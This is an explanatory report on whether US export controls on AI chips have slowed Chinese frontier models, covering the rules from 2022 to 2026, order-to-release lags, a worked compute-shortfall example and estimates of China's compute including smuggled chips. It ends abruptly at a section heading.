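# Chinese frontier AI models and US export controls: policy failure or the delay between buying chips and releasing models

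## What is the dispute, and what do the controls restrict?

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3, an AI model that came close to the best American ones on many standard tests. The release revived a dispute over whether strong Chinese models show that US export controls failed. The controls have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022.

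In Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026), analysts said that Kimi K3 narrowed the American lead and exposed the limits of the chip controls. Others saw nothing unusual in the model. *On Kimi K3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, put it about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. K3's provisional score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models.

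The dispute is over why the capability gap is as small as it is, and whether the controls have affected its size. The gap is the distance, in months or benchmark points, between the best Chinese model and the best American one. Hardly anyone denies that it exists, or that Chinese developers now build models near the frontier, meaning the highest general capability available at a given date.

### Three explanations

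According to the failure explanation, Chinese models are strong because the controls did not restrict what matters, or because Chinese companies evaded them. Anika Somaia, a Google DeepMind employee whose comments appear in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, makes the first argument. She says that the case for controls assumes computing power determines capability, and that Moonshot got round its shortage of chips by using them more cleverly. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) make the second argument in *Whack-a-Chip*, where they call the controls permeable and examine how Chinese companies, notably Tencent, circumvented them. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

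The two complaints are in tension. If Moonshot needed banned chips for K3, then chips matter and better enforcement would have hurt the company. Smuggling would be irrelevant if cleverness was enough to build K3 without those chips. The US government says Moonshot bought some, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

The delayed-effect explanation is that the controls work, but affect released models only after the investment-to-release lag, which is the time from ordering chips, or signing a rental contract, to releasing a model trained on them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with a model called R1, and many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offered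 an early version of the delayed-effect explanation, arguing that DeepSeek's success largely reflected the "lagging impact" of the first, flawed rules of October 2022. DeepSeek reported training V3, released a month before R1, on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. On this reading, R1 was evidence about the old rules and came too early to test the tighter ones.

The later-investment explanation is that China would trail by some months even without controls, because its companies invested later and less. Chip ownership before any rule applied gives this some support. By mid-2022 DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the best on the market, and CSIS counts only four other Chinese companies with that many. Moonshot is also younger and has fewer resources than the largest American developers, according to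 Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) instead attributes the months-long gap directly to the shortage of compute that the controls created.

The delayed-effect and later-investment explanations are separate claims, though people often confuse them because both concern timing. Suppose a Chinese company takes 18 months to turn a chip order into a model, and a new rule halves its orders in January. The effect on its models will not appear until July of the following year, when the gap should start to widen. Now suppose there is no rule, and the company places every order six months after its American rival. Its models will trail by six months every year, and no policy change will explain the gap. A six-month gap observed today fits either explanation, or a mixture in which a company that invested late is about to fall further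 behind as the controls take effect. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of what would have happened without the controls.

### Chips, training and running

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters (K3 has 2.8 trillion). Making and using a model both mostly involve multiplying huge tables of numbers. An AI chip, or GPU, does thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. The computing power these chips supply, mostly in data centres, is called compute. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them.

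A chip's usefulness depends on its memory and its links to other chips, as well as its raw speed. Thousands of chips have to work together on one model, so slow links between them (the interconnect) hold back the whole cluster. Each chip must also fetch parameters from memory fast enough to stay busy, so the best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor. The American rules have at various times targeted speed, links and memory.

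Developers train a model by repeatedly passing data through it and adjusting its parameters, which takes many connected chips a long time. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 chip-hours for V3, which would occupy 2,000 chips for about eight weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. This famous figure misled many readers because it covers only the final run, not the earlier experiments or the purchase of the hardware. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent spent $1.63 billion on chip servers.

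Running a finished model, called inference, takes compute every time somebody uses it, so the need for compute grows with the number of users. A developer can therefore own enough chips to train a model but too few to serve it. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of K3's launch because demand had strained its computing power.

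To compare stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing speed. The unit is convenient but rather crude. An H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, counts as one H100e for AI work, although its links to other chips are slower. An H20, a later and weaker chip for the same market, counts as about 0.15 H100e by Nvidia's specifications, but it has more memory than an H100, so that figure understates how well it runs models.

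A developer's compute stock is all the chips it can use at a given date, and its compute flow is the chips it adds over a period. A ban on sales restricts the flow but doesn't remove chips already in Chinese data centres, which is one reason to expect a delay before the ban affects Chinese models.

### The rules on chips, in order of date

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls. Most of them are formally licence requirements, which means an exporter has to ask BIS for permission and BIS can refuse. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a steady expansion since 2022 "in fits and starts", which matters here because each version of the controls left gaps.

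- 7 October 2022. BIS restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed. This stopped sales of the A100 and the upcoming H100, and officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. A chip with full processing power and slower links remained legal, however. Nvidia could blow tiny electrical fuses on a finished A100 to slow its links, which gave it the A800, and a little re-engineering turned the H100 into the H800. Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. The fix took until the following October, and Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the meantime exceeded $9 billion, including some chips of little use for AI.

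- 17 October 2023. BIS changed the thresholds to catch the A800, the H800 and comparable chips from other makers. With effect from 17 November it also required licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Weaker chips stayed legal, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Brookings puts its earnings from H20 sales to China at $12–15 billion in 2024. Remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre, often in a third country, without importing them, also stayed open.

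- 15 January 2025. In its last days the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, so the rule stopped nothing, though it did leave exporters unsure which older requirements still applied.

- April to August 2025. The Commerce Department banned the H20 in April, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department changed course and promised licences. By then Beijing had objections of its own: Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, citing security, and Nvidia ended production. Sales never resumed on any scale.

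- December 2025. President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20, while the newer Blackwell generation remained off limits. The next month Chinese customs officers received instructions to block H200 imports, according to the newsletter AI Central. Beijing wanted firms to confine their Nvidia purchases to operations abroad, whereas the American terms required the chips to stay in China. Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy, and by mid-May 2026 none of them had bought a single one.

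- 31 May 2026. BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, and some reporters, as in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*, described it as a new restriction. It was not. In BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the bureau confirmed that the requirement of November 2023 still applied. The doubt had arisen because the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into a section that BIS then declined to enforce. Some Chinese firms had apparently been buying through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia; the only figure for this is one anonymous source's guess of hundreds of thousands. The guidance did not restrict renting, and BIS told bona fide data-centre operators that they could go on using installed chips until further notice. Southeast Asian data centres were by then where Chinese firms looked for the compute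 to train their next models, as Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported.

- 19 November 2026. An interim final rule on remote access took effect (its official number is RIN 0694-AK50). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned buyers that meet reporting conditions. The rule exempts recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. Smaller rentals stay open as well.

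The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100e, enough to repeat V3's final training run in about five months. V3 is old and small by the standards of late 2026, so the threshold still bars Chinese companies from renting a frontier-sized cluster without a licence.

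Unlike its predecessors, the November rule can also take away compute that Chinese developers are using now, as well as chips they might have bought later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold 90 days to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". The rule is too recent for its effects to show in released models, though EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reported that Tencent said the same month that its next model would be late. At least one route to compute seems to remain, as Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

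### The rules on making chips

These restrictions would matter less if China could make equally good chips itself, and the United States has tried to prevent that too. In 2019 it began cutting off Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, from American technology. The October 2022 rule covered chipmaking equipment as well as finished chips, and BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the equipment controls. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has also had to do without the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

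These controls left older chipmaking methods available. In September 2023 Huawei announced a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, a more advanced product than many had expected from a company under embargo.

On 2 December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and on further equipment and software, and extended American jurisdiction to more goods made abroad, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A Chinese designer with a good processor would now have trouble finding the memory to put beside it. Nvidia could still sell finished chips with HBM already attached, and it went on selling one of these, the H20, until the following April. The November 2026 rule also narrowed the ways in which foreign factories may accept advanced orders from Chinese chip designers.

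### What "failed" can mean

If the controls were meant to keep China from having strong models, K3 is enough to show that they failed. CSIS defended them by a less demanding standard, concluding in its paper that controls could at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts.

Under a fairer test, which is much harder to apply, the controls fail if China would have trailed by the same number of months with free access to chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Scientific American that the controls had constrained Chinese labs' compute and that "they talk about it all the time". This is good evidence of a shortage, but it does not show how many months the shortage has set Chinese labs back. K3's place on the Chinese trend line does not show this either, because nobody has observed the line that Chinese models would have followed without controls.

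One can also ask whether China can deploy its models at scale. By that standard Moonshot's closed subscription page looks like a success for the controls, only days after its model had looked like their defeat. The success may have a cost. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI and a former government adviser, thinks the shortage of chips for serving customers is part of the reason why Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the files that allow anyone to run them. If he is right, the controls have helped to spread Chinese models around the world on other people's hardware. (OpenAI sells access to closed models and competes with the free ones, so Ball is not a neutral observer.)

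Under the last meaning, controls fail if they lead China to build its own chips sooner than it otherwise would. The delivery company Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained a model of 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022. Brookings argues that the controls had this effect because Beijing concluded that American suppliers were unreliable and decided to do without them. But some of the push for Chinese chips would probably have come anyway. One of Brookings's own examples is that China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market for years to let a national champion grow, although no American embargo had provoked it.

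How much this matters depends on how well the push goes. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, includes a scenario of strict enforcement. In it, installed American compute in 2030 is 17 times what Chinese firms can use if China's chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows fast. Brookings counts the unsold H200s as an American loss, because Nvidia has given up a market that Chinese chipmakers will inherit. But for anyone who wants Chinese developers to have less compute, the unsold chips are a gain for as long as those chipmakers cannot fill the orders.

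## How long does it take for a chip purchase to show up in a released model?

A developer that buys its own chips usually needs one to two years to turn an order into a released model. It can take about seven months if every stage goes well, or more than two and a half years if every stage is slow. This delay determines which version of the export controls a given model can be used to evaluate.

### From order to release

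Delivery of the chips is often the longest stage. An order of tens of thousands of GPUs normally takes half a year to arrive, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Meta, for example, waited six months for the 10,000 A100s it ordered to extend a research cluster.

Buyers wait longer for chips when demand is high. Nvidia announced its Blackwell generation in March 2024. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia’s Blackwell GPUs sold out for 12 months* reported that by October of that year a Morgan Stanley analyst was telling clients the chips were "booked out 12 months", so a new customer would receive nothing until late 2025. Waits were somewhat shorter in November 2026, when *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reported supply-chain estimates of 26 to 40 weeks for the B300, a later Blackwell chip, and 14 to 26 weeks for the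 GB300, which Nvidia sells in whole racks. Chinese companies cannot legally have these chips delivered to China, so these waits apply to their American rivals and to the foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies.

A delivered chip still needs a building with power, cooling and a network. For new buildings, Epoch AI assumes by default that 150 days pass between the finished roof and first operation. This covers fitting out the interior and installing and connecting the racks, and Epoch AI extends it when satellite images show no cooling or power equipment. The delay is probably shorter for chips in general. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes one quarter between sale and operation, which implies that about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were running.

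The best-known fast case is Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. According to NVIDIA (2024), construction took 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Epoch AI says a data centre of that size normally takes one to two years to build. xAI released Grok 3, which it trained on Colossus, in February 2025, less than a year after work on the site began. But the 122 days probably leave out part of the wait for chips. Buyers were waiting tens of weeks for H100s, so xAI must have either ordered many of them before construction started or received them ahead of other buyers.

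Before a large training run, developers test their ideas on small models. They seldom publish how long this takes, but it doesn't have to add to the lag, because a developer with older chips can experiment on those while the new ones are on order. xAI can't have done much research on Colossus in 19 days. A startup with no older chips would have to rent some or experiment after delivery, which could add months.

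The main training run comes next. DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3 imply a run of about eight weeks on 2,000 chips. Frontier runs tend to be longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 large language models released after 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months are a mistake, because a developer that starts later can use better methods and chips.

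That limit follows from how quickly algorithms and chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3 times a year and that the computing speed a dollar buys improves 1.35 times a year, for a combined factor of 4.05. Suppose the release date is fixed and the run lasts T years. A longer run has more time to compute, but it starts with methods and chips that are worse than those available at release by a factor of 4.05^T. The useful computation is therefore proportional to T × 4.05^(−T), which is largest when T = 1/ln(4.05), or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI's central estimate is that frontier runs will reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Following the trend back from May 2027 gives runs of about four months at the start of 2025 and seven or eight months at the end of 2026.

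Epoch AI thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a training run that has already started, so chips that arrive late can still contribute to a model that is only months from release.

After the main run, developers train the model further, for instance on reasoning problems, then test it and prepare the release. DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further, about a month after V3, though work on the two overlapped. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 for safety but gave testers only days for its later model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Epoch AI says only that the whole period between the end of training and the announcement is often "weeks or months".

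The table shows the sum of these figures in months. In the middle column, the one to three months for the final stage is a guess based on that vague phrase.

| Stage | Fast | Usual | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to delivery | 3 | 6–9 | 12 |
| Installation and power | under 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Small experiments, on older chips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main training run | 2 | 4–7 | 9 |
| Later training, testing and release | 1 | 1–3 | 6 |
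| Total | about 7 | 14–22 | about 32 |

"One to two years" holds for the usual case, but the extremes are well outside that range. The slow column is also rather artificial, since few projects would have bad luck at every stage.

The total does not include construction time. A developer can order chips while construction continues, so the building adds to the lag only if it takes longer than the chips do to arrive, which is usually the case for the largest projects. Epoch AI estimates that very large data centres and power plants take two to three years to build, and that Meta's Hyperion site, planned for more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, though it acknowledges that the true figure could be much smaller.

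This delay complicates comparisons between the two countries. An American company that builds its own gigawatt site may wait three years for the first model trained there, while a Chinese company that rents a few thousand chips may wait a few months. Current models therefore don't reflect all of America's extra spending either, so the capability gap at any given date understates the difference in what the two sides have already paid for.

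### Rented chips, owned chips and chipmaking equipment

Renting removes the first two stages for the developer. Google Cloud, for example, accepts reservations between six hours and three days ahead. Epoch AI counts the lead time for renting as roughly zero, at least for the hundreds or low thousands of chips that cloud companies commonly offer. That is enough for a training run on the scale of V3. The developer still needs time to train and finish the model, which takes about three months at V3's pace.

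Renting keeps the lag short only if the data centre already has the chips. Large rentals take longer because someone has to buy them first. If a data centre in Malaysia orders 20,000 Blackwells for a Chinese customer, the customer waits as long as it would if it had ordered the chips itself.

A government can also cut off rented chips quickly. The November 2026 rule gives data centres with Chinese customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster notes a separate 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that, at about the time the rule arrived, Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on, mostly from overseas providers, and has released a major model about every six months. If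 the rule restricts its compute, the effect should appear in its next model or the one after.

The full lag of 14 to 22 months applies to chips that a developer owns. A 2025 change in chip rules would start to affect Chinese models around 2027, or somewhat earlier if it applied to orders that Nvidia was about to deliver.

A shortage of new chips should affect a company's service before it affects the quality of its models. Newly installed chips can run existing models for users immediately, whereas training a new model takes months.

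Controls on chipmaking equipment take much longer to affect models. ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine, and Epoch AI estimates that an upgraded factory takes about two years to produce more chips. A new factory takes four to five years. The chips then have to go through the stages in the table. An equipment rule from 2025 would affect Chinese chip production in the late 2020s and Chinese models around 2030. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software probably fall in between, since a chipmaker needs new memory for every chip but keeps a lithography machine for years.

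An equipment control can seem harmless for years, as China's lack of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines shows. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* says that SMIC would have acquired at least one EUV machine in 2019 if the sale had gone ahead, and would probably have bought many more. SMIC's 7-nanometre phone processor of 2023 made the restriction look like a failure, but SMIC could reach 7 nanometres with older machines, at some cost, and the lack of EUV mattered more for getting beyond that. Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, which favours keeping the controls, describes SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometres because of them and projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in AI chips will widen to 17 times by 2027. Huawei's own published plans also suggest a widening gap, since they show its next chip, due in 2026, as less powerful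 than its best existing one.

### The delayed-effect argument

Within days of R1's release in January 2025, AI policy researchers Heim and Huang argued that it was premature to call the controls ineffective. In their view, "real" restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, because the H800, which was legal until then, was about as good as an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes.

Heim and Huang then pointed out that Chinese companies were still running data centres they had filled with tens of thousands of chips each before the restrictions, while American companies were building data centres for hundreds of thousands. A ban on new chips has little effect on a company whose existing chips are sufficient, so they expected the real test to come when Chinese companies needed to upgrade or expand. If the next generation of models required 100,000 chips for training, the controls would hurt Chinese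 developers badly. If it didn't, they expected the controls to limit how many users Chinese companies could serve and how much training data they could generate with their own models.

Heim and Huang strongly caution that all this assumes the controls work perfectly, "which they don't", citing smuggling and other loopholes. A delay explains why a working control has no visible effect yet, but it doesn't make a leaky control effective.

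A lag of 14 to 22 months fits DeepSeek well. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so with that lag it would have ordered the chips between February and October 2023, almost exactly the period when Chinese companies could buy the H800.

The same calculation gives the argument less support in the case of Kimi K3. A model released in July 2026 would rely on chips ordered between September 2024 and May 2025, at least eleven months after the tighter rule of October 2023. Moonshot tends to rent its chips, which makes the relevant dates later still. For the rule not to have had time to affect K3, the lag would have to be nearly three years, which is longer than even the lag in the table's slow column.

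Defenders of the controls have two better replies. First, the H20 remained legal for most of that period and remote access for all of it, so the rule had not cut Chinese companies off. This is probably true, but it concedes part of the case that the policy failed. Second, a cut in new purchases reduces the total stock of chips only gradually, as the worked example below shows. But defenders cannot start counting the lag again whenever Washington amends the rules, because no evidence could disprove an argument that always puts the effect two years away. Both the lag and the rule in question therefore have to be settled before the model comes out.

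The effect should also grow because chips keep improving. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) points out that the 2023 rule set a fixed performance threshold, at roughly the level of the H100. Each new generation of chips therefore increases what the rule denies to China. Lin and Heim, writing in The Wire China, say that leading chip designers triple performance from one generation to the next. At that rate, a buyer limited to chips at the threshold gets a third of the best available performance per chip after one generation and a ninth after two.

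The Foundation for American Innovation says that a generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and ship, and that most Blackwell orders would not arrive until late 2025. Installing those chips, then training and finishing a model on them, would usually take another 8 to 13 months. Many of the American models trained on Blackwell would therefore appear from mid-2026 onwards, and the widening gap between the US and China would not be fully visible until then.

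The ratios of a third and a ninth are probably too pessimistic about China, though. A company can compensate for weaker chips by using more of them and paying for the extra electricity, and the threshold doesn't apply to Chinese-made chips. Washington can also raise the threshold or make exceptions, as it did for the H200.

### A worked example

Suppose a country adds 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) a quarter for four quarters, and export controls then cut this to 40,000 a quarter. Suppose also that chips take six quarters to show up in a released model. In this invented example, the country's total stock of chips keeps growing after the controls, but more slowly.

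The country has 400,000 H100e at the end of the fourth quarter. A model released six quarters later is developed with those chips, the same number it would have had without controls, even though the controls have by then reduced purchases by 60% for a year and a half. A model released a year after that is developed with 560,000 H100e, 30% less than the 800,000 it would have had without controls.

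| Model released, in quarters after the last full quarter | Stock with controls (H100e) | Stock without controls (H100e) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0% |
| 7 | 440,000 | 500,000 | 12% |
| 8 | 480,000 | 600,000 | 20% |
| 10 | 560,000 | 800,000 | 30% |
| 14 | 720,000 | 1,200,000 | 40% |
| 18 | 880,000 | 1,600,000 | 45% |

Because of the lag, the cut has no effect on released models for six quarters, and the old stock then reduces its effect for years afterwards. If a model reflects n quarters of reduced purchases, the shortfall is 60n/(400 + 100n), which rises towards 60% but never reaches it. A country with a larger starting stock would have a smaller shortfall. With 1,200,000 H100e instead of 400,000, the 30% in the table would be 15%.

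The shortfall also amounts to a delay of 2.4 quarters, or about seven months. With controls, the country needs four quarters of further buying to reach 560,000 H100e, instead of the 1.6 it would have needed without them. Each further year of controls adds another seven months. This delay in compute would equal the delay in capability only if models depended on compute alone.

The example assumes constant purchases, but real purchases have grown fast, so a country's old chips protect it less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute stock has been growing about 2.2 times a year. If the country's stock would otherwise have grown at that rate, and controls removed 60% of every addition, the shortfall would be 33% after one year of reduced purchases and 48% after two, compared with 30% and 40% in the table.

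The example also leaves out wear and ageing. Among the five chip designs that Epoch AI studied from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. When the country retires its original 400,000 H100e, it will have only what it bought under the controls, and the shortfall will reach the full 60%. But a developer that cannot buy replacements will probably keep its old chips longer than an American one would, despite the higher running costs.

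Companies can also pool their chips. No model uses a whole country's chips, and the stock in the example might belong to ten companies. If some of them gave up training their own models and rented their chips to the strongest developer, that developer could train a larger model than before, even though the country's total stock was 30% smaller. However, chips in scattered data centres with slow links between them are hard to use for one training run.

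A single company can do something similar by moving chips from customers to training. Heim and Huang say that AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their compute on running models. If the share is 70%, then without controls, 240,000 of the 800,000 H100e would be available for training. A country with only 560,000 could still use 240,000 for training by raising training's share from 30% to 43%, but the entire shortage would then fall on the compute that serves users.

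Stockpiling before a ban matters most in the short run. Reports that Washington planned to restrict high-bandwidth memory appeared in July 2024, and the rule came in December. Lin and Heim think Chinese companies used those five months to stockpile enough memory to keep domestic chip production going for a while. If buyers in the example had similar warning and bought an extra 120,000 H100e in the last quarter before the controls, the 30% shortfall would fall to 15%. The model released six quarters after the last full quarter would draw on 520,000 H100e instead of 400,000, so the controls would at first give the country more compute than it would have had without them. Its models would fall behind only after the eighth quarter.

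## How much computing power can Chinese developers use, and where does it come from?

Chinese developers could probably use between 2 and 5 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, when the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million worldwide. In the most complete count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up four channels and arrived at 2.8 million.

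| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total comes from adding the four low ends and the four high ends. That would be too wide if the errors were independent, since all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. But Zakaria is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude, so a wide range seems right. In a companion article, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and serve China's models, and also got about 2.8 million. Zakaria and Corvino compared notes only after finishing, though with uncertainties this large the match may be partly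 luck.

### Legal imports

Legal purchases are the easiest channel to count, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Chinese customers bought roughly 198,000 A100s before October 2022, then 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the rules covered those chips too, and finally almost 1.5 million H20s. Chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, add only about 22,000 H100e. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and made the other three only for China.

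The H20s make up nearly half of the legal total even though each counts as only 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, the legal total would be more than 1.7 million H100e instead of 460,000.

This channel has added little since April 2025, first because Washington banned the H20 and later because Beijing discouraged purchases.

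### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the computing power in the country. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one based on chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and the other on chips resold in China.

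For the first estimate, it collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China, although prosecutors also believe that most of the front company's orders ended up there.
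- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only some 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. In November 2026, as Rhodium Group recounts, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its register of companies that American exporters may supply only with a licence.

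Epoch AI then discounted the allegations, because courts have not yet tested most of them, and scaled up the remainder to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of the total, a rate based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. The plausible range is 10% to 80%, enough to change the estimate eightfold. Epoch AI therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input thousands of times and records the spread of results. The median was about 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

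The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters had found dozens of distributors, so Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It assumed most of them handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, but raised the upper limit per seller for the months just after the H20 ban, when one seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million worth of chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of the chips pass through these sellers and scaled the result up. This gave about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

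The 660,000 figure comes from averaging the two sets of simulated results, with more weight on the first. Averaging skewed distributions like these raises the median, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and narrows the range. The low end of the combined estimate, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either estimate alone. The narrower range would be justified if the two methods' errors were unrelated, but both probably count some of the same chips, so the true range is likely wider.

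Other estimates are similar. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100e is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its count of sellers, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. The estimates can also change a lot because of a single case. News of the Supermicro indictment raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

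Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Smugglers have much less reason to deceive Chinese customs than Malaysian customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. At the prices in Epoch AI's cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 140,000 to 210,000 H100e.

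However, countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains AI chips. The discrepancy may also include some of the chips missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian sites, so it supports the 660,000 figure but does not increase it.

Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025. In October 2026, it seized a shipment of servers that officials said had been declared as electric components and were bound for another Asian country (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The seizure fits the pattern in the trade data, but the shipment was worth less than half a percent of the discrepancy.

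The true total could be well above the median. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it examined six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips. At roughly 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100e, 1.5 gigawatts is 1 to 1.5 million H100e, towards the top of Epoch AI's range. However, their estimate was published later than Epoch AI's and may include chips that arrived in 2026.

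### Remote access

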